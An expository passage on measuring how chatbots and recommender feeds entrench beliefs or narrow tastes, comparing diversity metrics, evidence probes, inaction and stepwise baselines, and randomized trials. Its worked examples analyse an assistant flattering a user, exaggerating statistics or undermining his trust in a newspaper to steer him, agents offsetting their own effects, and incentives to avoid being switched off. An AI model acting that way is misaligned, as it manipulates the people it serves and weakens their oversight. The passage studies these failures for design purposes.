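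A designer therefore needs to measure exposure and taste separately. The random recommender showed as much variety at the end as at the beginning, so a count of what it showed would not reveal the drift in what the user liked. Exposure can also narrow while taste stays broad, as when a feed offers somebody only football although she would still enjoy a cooking program.

Tastes are harder to measure than beliefs. Clicks are a poor guide because people can only click on what the system shows them. Jiang and colleagues list the lack of a good proxy for users' hidden interests as a limitation of their work. One option is to occasionally let people choose from a menu that offers every topic equally.

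Either way, the designer needs a number for variety. Simply counting topics won't do, because someone who spends 97% of her time on one topic and 1% on each of three others would count as having four. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and they often solve it with an effective number:

$$N = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of topic $i$. If four topics have 25% each, then $N = 4$. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the sum is 0.94 and $N$ is about 2.6. This reader has about as much variety as someone who divides her time equally between two or three topics.

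Suppose her shares were 70, 10, 10 and 10% when she joined a news service, and that over the next year she would have developed her other interests until all four were equal. The service keeps giving her what she clicked on in the first week, and her shares don't change. Her penalty is |2.6 − 2.6| = 0 against a static baseline and |2.6 − 4| = 1.4 against the natural baseline. If the service had let her interests grow, her penalty against the static baseline would have been 1.4.

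Jiang and colleagues' own measure has this weakness. They track the distance between a user's current interests and her initial ones,

$$\lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert_2$$

where $\mu_t$ lists her interest in every item at time $t$. This suits their purpose, which is to find out when interests run to extremes. But the distance grows in the same way whether she loses nine interests or gains nine, and a recommender that never let her acquire a new one could have a perfect score. The remedies they recommend, continual random exploration and a steady supply of new items, are ones that could also help a user's interests to broaden, but their measure would not give a recommender any credit for that.

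The effective number ignores which topics a person follows, so a reader who goes from 70% gardening to 70% crime stays at 2.6. It also depends on how the designer draws the categories. Four football leagues count as four topics if each has its own label, but as one if they are all labelled "sport". If a reader follows four topics but gets only one side's opinion on each, the designer should count viewpoints as well. The result also depends on the formula. Another common version, one divided by the sum of the squared shares, gives the same reader 1.9 instead of 2.6. Designers should settle these choices before they look at the data, or they may pick the version that makes their system look best.

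### Openness to evidence

Assistant C's influence on Tom would show if somebody gave him new accident figures and watched how he responded. An evidence probe is a systematic version of this test. Researchers randomly assign people to use a system or not, and afterwards ask everyone what they believe. They then show everyone the same new evidence, from a source other than the system, and ask again. If the system's users change their beliefs less than the others do, the system has made them less open to evidence. Some of the evidence should support people's existing views and some should go against them, because a person may have become less responsive to one kind and more responsive to the other.

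How far people change their beliefs in response to evidence depends on how confident they were at the start, as well as on how open they are to it. For example, two people might each learn a fact that is four times as likely if their belief is false as if it is true. The one who gave her belief a probability of 0.60 should drop to 0.27, while the one who gave it 0.99 should drop only to 0.96. Both changes give the fact its full weight, but the first is 33 percentage points and the second is 3. A probe that compared only the size of these changes would wrongly rate the more confident person as less open to evidence.

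Odds avoid the problem, because the same fact should divide both people's odds by four. The weight that someone gives to the evidence is

$$w = \frac{\ln o_1 - \ln o_0}{\ln L}$$

where $o_0$ and $o_1$ are their odds before and after seeing it, and $L$ is how many times as likely the evidence is if their belief is true as if it is false (here 1/4). A value of 1 means that they gave it full weight, and 0 that they ignored it. Someone whose odds fall from 6:1 to 4:1, when they should have fallen to 1.5:1, has a $w$ of about 0.29. Nobody knows the exact $L$ of a newspaper article, but if both groups read the same article, then $L$ is the same for both. Researchers can simply compare how far the logarithm of the odds moved.

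Researchers might be able to infer openness to evidence from confidence instead of probing it directly. Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) found a strong connection between the two in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*. People watched a cloud of moving dots, judged whether it was drifting left or right, and said how sure they were. They then saw more dots, which always moved in the same direction as before, and could change their answer. The researchers altered the display so that people became more confident but no more accurate. Among 28 participants, those whose confidence rose most also had the largest drop in changes of mind.

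Rollwage and colleagues modeled people's answers and response times to separate two possible reasons why confident people change their minds less often. They started further from changing their minds, which can be reasonable. They also gave less weight to evidence against their first answer, a bias that had the larger effect. In brain recordings from 25 people, the response to contrary evidence largely disappeared after confident decisions.

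But Boldt, Sun and Desender (2025), in *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, found something close to the opposite. They reanalyzed nine datasets from 176 people who had judged the average color of eight shapes. When deciding how confident to be, these people gave too much weight to the shapes that conflicted with their choice. The tasks differ, since these participants assessed a single display and received no new evidence later. Still, if the relationship can vary this much between simple judgments about dots and colors, it would be risky to assume it is the same for beliefs about vaccines or a bypass.

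*Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) comes closest to an evidence probe with a chatbot. In the study, 115 people looked into a disputed question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, using either an ordinary web search or a GPT-4 chatbot with or without references. All the systems drew on the same balanced collection of documents. Afterwards, everyone rated two new articles, one on each side. On a five-point scale, people who had used the web search agreed with the article on their own side 0.80 points more than with the opposing one. The gap was 1.79 points for people who had used the chatbot without references and 1.89 for those who had used it with them.

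Participants' own attitudes hardly changed, and the changes did not differ significantly between the groups. A researcher who measured only position would have concluded that how people searched made no difference. One possible explanation for the effect this researcher would have missed is that people asked the chatbots more one-sided questions than they asked the search engine.

In a follow-up, chatbots biased toward the user's view produced a gap of 2.44, compared with 1.84 for neutral ones. Chatbots biased against it produced a gap of 1.51, not significantly smaller than the neutral figure. So it seems easier to make people less receptive to the other side than more receptive, at least in a single session.

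This experiment lacks the last step of a probe. It measured how much people agreed with the articles, but did not measure their own views again after they had read them. Someone can disagree with an article and still become a little less sure of their own view. Repeating the attitude question at the end would have shown whether this happened, with little extra effort.

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, also came close. Their 83 participants discussed whether economic growth helps the environment with a chatbot that agreed with them, opposed them or gave both sides. They then discussed it with a research assistant, who used the same set of arguments to disagree with everyone. Of those who had talked to the opposing chatbot, 59% changed their stated opinion, compared with 33% for the agreeing chatbot and 31% for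 the balanced one. But the researchers counted only changes between the start and end of the chatbot conversation, so the figures measure how persuasive the chatbots were, not how people responded to the assistant's arguments. The difference between the opposing and agreeing chatbots was also not statistically significant.

Politeness toward the assistant may be an unreliable sign of openness. People who had previously talked to the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of their exchanges with the assistant, more than either of the other groups. They may have been more open to the assistant's case, or they may just have picked up the chatbot's manners.

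*The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) offers a behavioral measure that doesn't require anyone to change their mind. People write down reasons for a view they oppose, and people who hold that view rate those reasons. A writer passes if the raters agree with her reasons as much as with those written by real supporters. The test measures whether she understands the other side and could complement a probe, but she might understand an argument well and still give it no weight.

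An evidence probe can also miss entrenchment, because a system can keep a belief in place without making anyone less open to evidence. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people on how this happens. People tend to choose search terms that lean toward what they already believe, such as "caffeine health risks", and the search engine returns results that match. Few do this deliberately; when people chose a food or drink to look up, only 8% said they had picked their search terms to confirm their beliefs.

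In one study, 751 people rated how healthy they thought caffeine was, searched Google and rated it again. Half used their own search terms and half had to use "caffeine health benefits and risks". Each extra point on the first rating went with 0.64 extra points on the second among people who used their own terms, and 0.55 among the others. Prior beliefs therefore had modestly less influence on final beliefs when people saw broader results. In another study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Those who got a broad answer came away with more positive beliefs than those who got a narrow one, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and found the answer just as useful and relevant.

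Leung and Urminsky also ran a check that resembles a probe. They told 251 people that they were looking at search results for caffeine's benefits, its risks or both, but showed everyone the same balanced page. The three groups' beliefs afterwards did not differ significantly, so the content of the results mattered, not the search term. But these people had not used a narrow system first, so the check can't show whether such a system makes anyone less open to evidence.

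These studies suggest that people who search narrowly are often willing to change their minds but see little that would lead them to. Leung and Urminsky caution that this may not hold for strong convictions. Where it does hold, a probe would find these people as open as anyone else, so a designer who relied on the probe alone would not notice if a search engine had kept their beliefs in place. To detect that, the designer would have to compare their beliefs before the probe with those of similar people after a broader search.

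## Choosing a baseline of natural change

Tom's natural baseline of 0.43 came from imagining ten weeks without an assistant. Assistant B, which never mentioned the bypass, would have left him at the same figure, so either could serve as the comparison. But these two baselines often differ. Without an assistant, Tom might have used a search engine or asked a colleague who hates the bypass, and ended up with a different belief in each case. The same chatbot can therefore have a large penalty under one baseline and none under another.

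The table lists five things that "without the system's influence" could mean.

| Baseline | What would have happened instead | Does a confirming chatbot deviate from it? | Does a narrowing feed deviate from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action from the start | The system never did anything | Yes, by as much as the person would have changed by now | Yes, if the person's range would have been wider by now |
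| No action at this step | The system behaved as it did until now, then did nothing | Yes, while the person still gets evidence from elsewhere | Yes, by the narrowing it causes in that step |
| Random recommender | Chance decided what the person saw | Rarely applicable | Yes, but so does almost any useful feed |
| Unbiased information | The person saw a fair sample of the evidence | Yes, but a chatbot that stays silent may deviate too | Yes for disputed facts, unclear for tastes |
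| Human adviser | The person asked a competent human | Yes, if the human would have changed their mind | Yes, if the human would have offered more variety |

### Influence as a difference from inaction

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines influence by comparison with inaction. It describes a person at time $t$ by a cognitive state $\theta_t$, which covers everything that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The sequence of these states over $H$ steps is a trajectory, $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$. A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the system chooses its actions, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. People and events are partly unpredictable, so each policy leads to a probability distribution over trajectories. A policy influences the person if

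$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

This definition doesn't require the person to change, so preventing change counts as influence. Assistant A therefore influences Tom, and Assistant B does not.

In one of the paper's examples, a system can make a man called Bob a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories, and he returns to his former self when it stops. Suppose he is already a conspiracy theorist when designers record what he wants, and they train the system to satisfy those wishes from then on. The best policy is to show him conspiracy theories at every step. Bob never changes, so a static penalty would be zero. But he would have recovered after one step if the system had done nothing, so the policy does influence him. The paper's term for this is reward lock-in, in which a person is "unnaturally kept" in one state.

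The definition gives only a yes or no, so a designer who wants a penalty has to add a measure of distance. It is also very sensitive. Someone who reaches the same opinion a week earlier than they otherwise would have counts as influenced, and so does a student whose tutoring program works. Kanwal and Tran object to a stricter rule from the same paper, which allows a policy only if the person would prefer it to inaction from every cognitive state they might reach. They expect this rule to recommend inaction in many real situations, which the paper acknowledges is possible. Their objection is about what a system should be allowed to do, so inaction can still be a good reference point for detecting influence, welcome or not.

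### Probabilities instead of single outcomes

The definition compares distributions because comparing single courses of events would count accidents as influence. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He gets apricots instead of biscuits, which helps to tip his vote, and his candidate wins. Compared with what would have happened after biscuits, the breakfast had an enormous impact. But nobody could have predicted it, and many other small events could have swung the election. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore ask what someone could have predicted from knowing that the AI was switched on.

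To make this workable, they sort possible worlds into groups according to a list of variables, and ignore differences within a group. One of their measures is

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

where $V_w$ is the list of values in world $w$, $X$ means that someone turned the AI on, and $\neg X$ that nobody did. They want millions or even billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, because their concern is an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. For Tom, his belief about the bypass is enough. Suppose that without an assistant he has a 60% chance of dropping to 0.43 by week ten and a 40% chance of staying at 0.70. With Assistant A he is certain to stay at 0.70, so $R = 1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. Now suppose that one of Assistant B's recipes happens to send him to the newsagent on the day the accident figures come out. That errand may change his mind, but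 recipes are just as likely to keep him at home that day, so $R$ is zero.

The groups can be too broad. A designer who recorded only whether Tom was above or below 0.50 would not notice an assistant that held him at 0.70 when he would otherwise have fallen to 0.55. The groups can also be too fine. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a system that is very good at predicting the consequences of its actions will predict that every action changes something, and may stop acting altogether.

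Even with well-chosen groups, equal probabilities don't guarantee that a system had no effect on anyone, because opposite effects on different people can cancel out, as they can in averages.

### Ten weeks under two kinds of inaction

A baseline in which the system does nothing can start at different times. The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the system had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline keeps everything the system has done so far except its latest action.

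Suppose that Tom, left alone, closes a fifth of the gap between his belief and 0.40 each week. After $t$ weeks his belief would be

$$n_t = 0.40 + 0.30 \times 0.8^t$$

which gives 0.64 after one week and 0.43 after ten. Assistant A holds him at 0.70, so the penalty from the inaction baseline in week $t$ is $0.70 - n_t$. The stepwise baseline starts each week from where Tom actually is. That is always 0.70, and a week without the assistant would always take him to 0.64, so the penalty is always 0.06.

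| | Tom's belief if left alone from the start | Inaction penalty | Stepwise penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Week 2 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Week 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Week 10 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Sum over all ten weeks | | 1.93 | 0.60 |

Both baselines detect the confirming assistant. The inaction penalty measures how far Tom is from where he would have been, so it grows as long as the assistant holds him back. The stepwise penalty measures the effect of one week's replies, so it would drop to zero at once if the assistant stopped agreeing with him after the first week. The inaction penalty would fall from 0.06 to 0.05 and then 0.04, because Tom would still be a week behind.

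An auditor who wants to know how far Tom's belief is from its natural course should use the inaction baseline. Adding up the stepwise penalties gives 0.60, more than twice the real difference of 0.27, because the assistant prevents the same drop of 0.06 every week. The stepwise baseline is more useful for checking whether last week's update made the assistant more agreeable.

A feed works the same way. The news reader's effective number of topics would have risen from 2.6 to 4 over a year. If that rise would have been steady, a feed that keeps her at 2.6 has a stepwise penalty of about 0.12 every month, while its inaction penalty climbs from about 0.12 in the first month to 1.4 in the twelfth.

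### Offsetting

Suppose Assistant A holds Tom at 0.70 for five weeks, and then its developers introduce a penalty. By the end of week six, he would naturally have been at 0.48. If the assistant stays off the subject that week, he falls only to 0.64, and the penalty under the inaction baseline is 0.16. If it pushes him to 0.48 within the week, the penalty is zero. The inaction baseline can therefore reward the assistant for hurrying him to where he would have been, even if it does so by exaggerating the accident figures. The stepwise baseline reverses the penalties, giving zero for leaving him alone and 0.16 for hurrying him.

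Offsetting occurs when a system undoes its own past effects to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues produced it in a simulated room where a conveyor belt carries a vase toward a fall. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. With the inaction baseline, five of the eight versions of their penalty for deviating from the baseline led agents to rescue the vase, collect the points and put it back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counted as a deviation for as long as it stayed intact. None of the eight versions led to offsetting with the stepwise baseline, which penalizes each action only once, when the agent also earns the reward for it.

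With people, this kind of offsetting could itself cause entrenchment. Suppose Tom asks for a lesson in reading accident statistics, and the lesson brings him down to 0.20. The assistant has already received its reward for the lesson, but Tom is now well below his natural course, so under the inaction baseline the assistant would gain by confusing him again.

Yet some offsetting is desirable. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of a robot that opens the front door on its way to the store. It should close the door behind it, but under the stepwise baseline the open door is already part of the default, so the robot has no reason to. The equivalent for a chatbot is taking back a mistake. If the assistant told Tom in week one that his sister sees only part of the picture, it ought to be able to say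 later that this was unfair. A stepwise penalty discourages the retraction, because it changes what Tom would otherwise have gone on believing.

Her proposal is to keep the inaction baseline and let the reward for the task prevent the bad kind of offsetting. The agent would earn points for as long as the vase is intact, or Tom understands the statistics, and would lose them by undoing its work. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

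- A reward large enough to stop the system from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore other harm that comes with the finished task.
- Many tasks have no finished state. A conversation, for example, can earn rewards all the way through.
- A system that keeps earning points after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Vika also suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the system receives a reward. After the lesson, the baseline would restart with Tom at 0.20, and the assistant would gain nothing by confusing him. But this assumes rewards are rare. If a chatbot receives one for every reply, the baseline restarts with every reply and becomes the stepwise baseline.

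*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes a compromise in which the system is compared with inaction over a limited period, so that it has a reason to undo recent effects but not old ones. The paper points out that reversing a change from long ago can do serious harm, because people have made decisions that depend on it. Someone who trained as a nurse partly because of what an app suggested two years ago would not want the app to steer her back to the interests she would otherwise have had.

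### Delayed effects

The simplest stepwise comparison looks only one step ahead, so it misses effects that take longer to appear. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time it hits the ground, the baseline also contains a falling vase, so the agent is never penalized.

Suppose Assistant C tells Tom in week one, instead of week eleven, that the local paper invents its accident figures. His belief still falls to 0.64 that week, as it would have anyway, but from then on he closes only a twentieth of the remaining gap each week instead of a fifth. The one-step penalty is zero in week one because his belief matches the baseline. It stays zero in later weeks because each new baseline starts with Tom already distrusting the paper. After ten weeks his belief is at 0.55 instead of 0.43.

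Inaction rollouts address this problem. At each step, the designer simulates two futures in which the system does nothing more, one starting after its latest action and the other starting as if it had not taken that action. The difference between the two futures is the delayed effect. Krakovna and colleagues compare the futures at every later step and give less weight to more distant ones. Applied to Tom's belief, this becomes

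$$d_t = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \left| x_{t+k} - x'_{t+k} \right|$$

where $x_{t+k}$ is his simulated belief $k$ weeks later if the assistant makes its remark, $x'_{t+k}$ is the same thing if it doesn't, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that sets how quickly the weights shrink. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the remark about the newspaper costs about 0.08. On the same scale, one week of plain agreement costs 0.02, because Tom soon starts to catch up once it stops. The calculation treats lasting damage to his trust in a source of evidence as nearly four times as serious as a week of flattery, although the flattery is the only one of the two that a one-step comparison would notice. An earlier method compares the two futures at a single later date, which is easier to compute but misses anything that happens after that date.

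Rollouts don't give the assistant a reason to take its remark back. In another of Vika's examples, a car accelerates toward a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. The penalty for the predicted collision applies as soon as the car accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. Driving on is then the default and adds no penalty, while braking would probably add one. Similarly, an assistant that has already incurred the penalty for undermining the newspaper adds no penalty by letting its remark stand, but would probably add one by taking it back.

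The stepwise baseline has a related weakness with people who depend heavily on a system. If Tom has cancelled the paper and stopped talking to his sister about the roads, no new evidence reaches him, and a week of silence from the assistant would leave him at 0.70. Agreeing with him then carries no penalty, even with rollouts, because neither simulated future contains new evidence. The inaction baseline would still give a penalty of 0.27 in week ten, because it includes the newspaper and the conversations with his sister that he would have had without the assistant.

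### What a chatbot does when it does nothing

A robot can do nothing by standing still, but a chatbot that has been asked a question has no obvious equivalent. Naiff and Goel suggest an empty reply. If Tom asks whether the bypass is dangerous and gets a blank screen, he will probably assume something has broken, and ask again or look elsewhere. A refusal to discuss the subject might make him suspect a cover-up. Without a chatbot, he might have asked his sister.

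These alternatives suit different questions. The best comparison for measuring a whole product's effect on people is life without it, including the conversations that the chatbot replaces. This is close to what Armstrong and Levinstein mean by an AI that nobody turned on. An idle chatbot is a slightly different baseline because, as Lindner and colleagues note, a system's mere presence can have effects. Someone with an assistant on their phone may get out of the habit of asking friends, even about subjects on which the assistant says nothing. A better comparison for measuring the effect of agreement in particular is the answer that the same chatbot would give to someone who asked the same question without revealing an opinion.

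The choice of baseline is also partly arbitrary for feeds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* notes that studies of amplification on social media most often compare an algorithm's feed with one in reverse chronological order. Other studies use a different recommender, random recommendations or no platform as the baseline. In its clickbait example, the paper treats ordinary news as the default because a feed ranked by users' votes would probably show it, and describes this choice as somewhat arbitrary. A chronological feed is easy to build, but it still favors whoever posts most often. If a reader's friends post only about football, a narrowing algorithm may look no worse than the chronological feed.

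Doing nothing can also be dangerous, and harmful actions then look acceptable by comparison. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road. If it stops steering, the car crashes, so the penalty for spilling coffee in the car is zero, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Similarly, a chatbot might give a misleading answer halfway through explaining how to reduce the dose of a medicine. The answer could seem harmless compared with sudden silence, which might leave the patient with a half-understood plan. Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing inaction in such cases with a policy that experts know to be safe, though they say designing one takes a long time and isn't always possible.

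### A recommender that picks at random

Carroll and colleagues began with an ideal when they defined natural change for users of recommender systems. They imagined an "omniscient" user who has direct access to all content, can process it, and fully controls how her preferences develop. She doesn't depend on the small and biased selection that a recommender offers, so if her tastes narrowed, it would be because she had seen the alternatives and didn't want them.

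Nobody can collect data from such a user, so they approximated her with people who see random selections. The recommender doesn't choose what these people see, and it can't give them a false impression of what else is available. This is also one of the few baselines a company could run, by giving random content to a small group of users for a while.

But people don't normally come across content at random. They find music through friends, shops, films and their own searches, and most would close an app that showed them a random mix of videos. A random sample is also very different from seeing everything, because it may never include the three jazz records that an omniscient user would love and could go straight to. It also reflects the makeup of the catalog, so if half the videos on a platform are about video games, about half of the "natural" selection will be too.

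Random content can itself change people. Jiang and colleagues found that interests drifted toward extremes even with a random recommender. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users' preferences also drifted under random content, but in the opposite direction from their drift under the other recommenders. The simulated users gradually adopt whatever preferences are convenient given what they expect the system to show them, so with a random recommender they adapt to randomness. The "natural" shift in this experiment is therefore the effect of one particular feed, and a penalty based on it would push other feeds toward the same effect.

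The random baseline also makes it hard to tell a narrowing feed from a good one if the designer compares the content people see. Suppose a catalog has 100 equally common topics, so a random feed has an effective number of 100 topics. The feed that keeps the news reader at 2.6 topics deviates from this baseline by 97.4, and one that lets her interests grow naturally to 4 deviates by 96. The difference of 1.4 is what matters, but it is small compared with either deviation. Carroll and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the preferences people develop instead of the content they see, but they then have to predict how random content would change those preferences.

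For chatbots, random replies usually make no sense, except in cases like Batista and Griffiths's number game, where random examples of the true rule are unbiased evidence.

### What happens by default and what should happen

A reader of Krakovna's post asked whether a baseline should take into account whether the default is good or bad, since a system surely ought to act if doing nothing means that a pedestrian dies. Krakovna replied that a baseline is meant to indicate what happens by default, not what should happen, so that effects the system did not cause can be filtered out. Saying what should happen usually requires human judgment about the particular situation, and impact penalties are meant to avoid relying on that judgment.

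Both kinds of inaction fit this description, and the random recommender is meant to. The baselines of unbiased information and a human adviser do not fit, because they represent what a person ought to have had.

The case for using unbiased information as the baseline is that a person's ordinary surroundings may be no better than the chatbot. If all of Tom's friends share his mistake and he never reads the paper, he would have stayed at 0.70 anyway, so a chatbot that agrees with him gets no penalty under an inaction baseline. It does get one when compared with a fair account of the evidence, but so does Assistant B, which never mentions the figures. The unbiased-information baseline measures both influence and failure to inform, so a designer who wants to separate them needs an inaction baseline too.

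Somebody also has to decide what counts as unbiased. The bypass may have fewer accidents per mile driven but more in total, because it carries more traffic. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* briefly considers judging a system's actions as the person would under "correct" beliefs, so that the system gains nothing by deceiving them. But it warns that separating beliefs from preferences in this way already involves value judgments. It also doubts that anyone could put a real person into the fully informed and impartial state that some philosophers treat as ideal. As for tastes, a fair sample of music could introduce a disco fan to hip-hop, but it would not determine how much she should like it.

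A human adviser is easier to picture and is a realistic alternative for many uses of chatbots. People used to take their symptoms to a doctor and their quarrels to a friend. Cheng and colleagues compared how often models and humans affirm people's actions, although the comparison covers replies, not what people believe after reading them. For a feed, the adviser might be a librarian or the editor of a newspaper's front page. In a comment on Krakovna's post, the researcher Alex Turner similarly suggested training a "dumber" AI policy that does what would normally happen and using it as the baseline instead of inaction.

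The result depends heavily on which human the designer chooses. Tom's sister would have corrected him, while his colleague who hates the bypass would have agreed with him even more warmly than Assistant A did. An editor may narrow what readers see just as much as an algorithm. People also don't always accept the advice they receive. Joe Riley did not accept his oncologist's advice, and a baseline in which he believed it would attribute his whole mistake to the AI tools, even if he would have made it without them.

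## Comparing feed users with a control group

The most direct way to estimate natural change is to randomly choose who gets the system and ask everyone the same questions before and after. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, even in ways nobody thought to measure, such as which newspapers they read or how much their relatives talk to them. The average change among people without the system (the control group) therefore estimates how much the users would have changed without it.

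In the notation of Tom's case, the control group's average change is an estimate of natural change, $N$. The users' average change is an estimate of $N + I$, which is natural change plus the system's influence. Subtracting the control group's change leaves the influence:

$$I \approx \left(\bar y^{\,\text{users}}_{\text{after}} - \bar y^{\,\text{users}}_{\text{before}}\right) - \left(\bar y^{\,\text{control}}_{\text{after}} - \bar y^{\,\text{control}}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

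Suppose 1,000 people share Tom's belief about the bypass and give it an average probability of 0.70. Half of them spend ten weeks with a feed full of posts by people who hate the bypass, and their average falls to 0.66. The other half go without the feed, and their average falls to 0.58. The feed therefore prevented a drop of 0.08, two-thirds of the natural change of 0.12. A static baseline compares the users only with their own starting point, so it would give the feed a small penalty for seeming to make them slightly less sure.

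This method estimates natural change only for people using whatever the control group used instead of the feed being studied. If the control group used a chronological feed, the result does not show how people would change without the platform.

### How many people a trial needs

It is hard to tell when a feed has kept a user from changing his mind, because he looks exactly like a user who would never have changed it. Researchers can only compare the share of people who changed their minds in each group and look for a shortfall among feed users. That shortfall can't be larger than the share who changed in the control group.

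The number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ is the share of the control group who change their minds, $p_2$ is the share of users who do, and $\bar p$ is the average of the two. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, counting differences in either direction. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which researchers call 80% power.

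| Share who would change without the system | Share who change with it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 435 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 10% | 9% | 13,500 |
| 2% | 12% | 100 |

A trial with 100 people per group would probably detect the feed in the last row, which converts a tenth of its users to a new opinion. Detecting a feed that prevents half the cases of a rare change requires a trial more than twenty times as large, and detecting one that prevents a tenth of the cases of a fairly common change requires a larger trial still. Researchers who choose a sample size suited to detecting persuasion can therefore easily miss entrenchment.

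### How often adults change their minds

Which row applies depends on how often people change their minds for good, and this seems to be rare. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, studied 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed groups of US adults three times each, about two years apart. They used the first two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to predict the third:

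$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \phi\beta y_2 + (1-\phi)\beta y_1$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, and $\phi$ is the weight of the second answer relative to the first. If people who changed their answer between the first two interviews kept their new view, the second answer predicts the third better than the first does, and $\phi$ is close to 1. If they were only wavering, both answers predict the third equally well, and $\phi$ is 0.5.

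Kiley and Vaisey concluded that most of the change in people's answers was temporary or came from measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and in public behavior such as going to church.

A year later, Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, tested the same questions separately in each of the survey's three panels, for a total of 536 data sets. Models in which everyone has a settled disposition fit best in 71% of these, and models with some lasting change in 16%. The rest were inconclusive. The results favored lasting change in every panel for only three questions: whether people read a newspaper, go to bars and have a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, which should detect lasting change there because a gun stays in the home until its owner gets rid of it.

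*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) disputes that adults change so little, citing studies that followed people for longer and found changes after major life transitions.

Vaisey and Kiley caution that neither of their methods can measure what share of people change, so the 10% and 2% in the table are assumptions. The share also depends on how long the trial lasts. If 10% of people would change their view of some issue over four years, at a steady rate, only about 0.3% would do so in a seven-week trial. Researchers would then need about 14,000 people per group to detect a feed that halved that share.

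Temporary changes also make the feed's effect harder to detect. Suppose 2% of people change their minds for good and another 15% temporarily change their answers between the two surveys. If the feed halves the share who change for good, 17% of the control group and 16% of the users will have changed their answers. The trial would then need about 21,600 people per group instead of 2,300. A third survey some months later would help, because researchers could count only the people who had kept their new answer.

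Researchers can also look for entrenchment where beliefs or tastes are changing more, such as among young people or in opinions about a recent event. If hardly anyone in the control group changes, a feed has almost no change to prevent, so a trial that finds no difference is weak evidence about what the feed would do when people are reconsidering.

### Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook

The largest of the feed experiments reduced content from like-minded sources, which might be expected to entrench users' views. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured what US adults saw on Facebook in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. About one user in five got more than three-quarters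 of their content from like-minded sources.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 23,377 users from late September to late December 2020, a period that included the presidential election. For half of them, Facebook moved everything from like-minded sources down the feed, whether or not it was about politics. Like-minded sources then made up 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. In surveys after the election, while the change was still in force, the two groups did not differ measurably on any of eight attitudes, including hostility toward the other party, how extreme their views were and whether they believed false claims about the election. Seven of the eight estimated effects were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of the eight.

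If like-minded posts in the ordinary feed had been keeping many users from becoming more moderate, the people in this experiment who saw fewer such posts should have moderated more than those with the ordinary feed. They did not, which is good evidence against a strong effect on most users' political attitudes over three months.

The comparison could still miss a weaker effect. Suppose that 10% of users would have become more moderate by a full standard deviation if they had seen fewer like-minded posts, and that the ordinary feed prevented half of these changes. The averages of the two groups would differ by only 0.05 standard deviations, well within the range that the researchers could not rule out.

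The replacement posts may not have given people much reason to reconsider either. The share of posts from the other side rose by 7 percentage points, and the share from sources with no clear leaning rose by 10. People in the treatment group also clicked on, liked or shared a larger proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw, so most of the change to the feed involved posts that weren't political.

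### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Nyhan and colleagues avoided increasing people's exposure to like-minded content because of the ethical risk. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did increase it, but only for a single session, in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that looked like YouTube, with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After an opening video, participants picked what to watch next from four recommendations, up to four times. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for the rest they were evenly split. Liberals and conservatives always started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one chosen at random.

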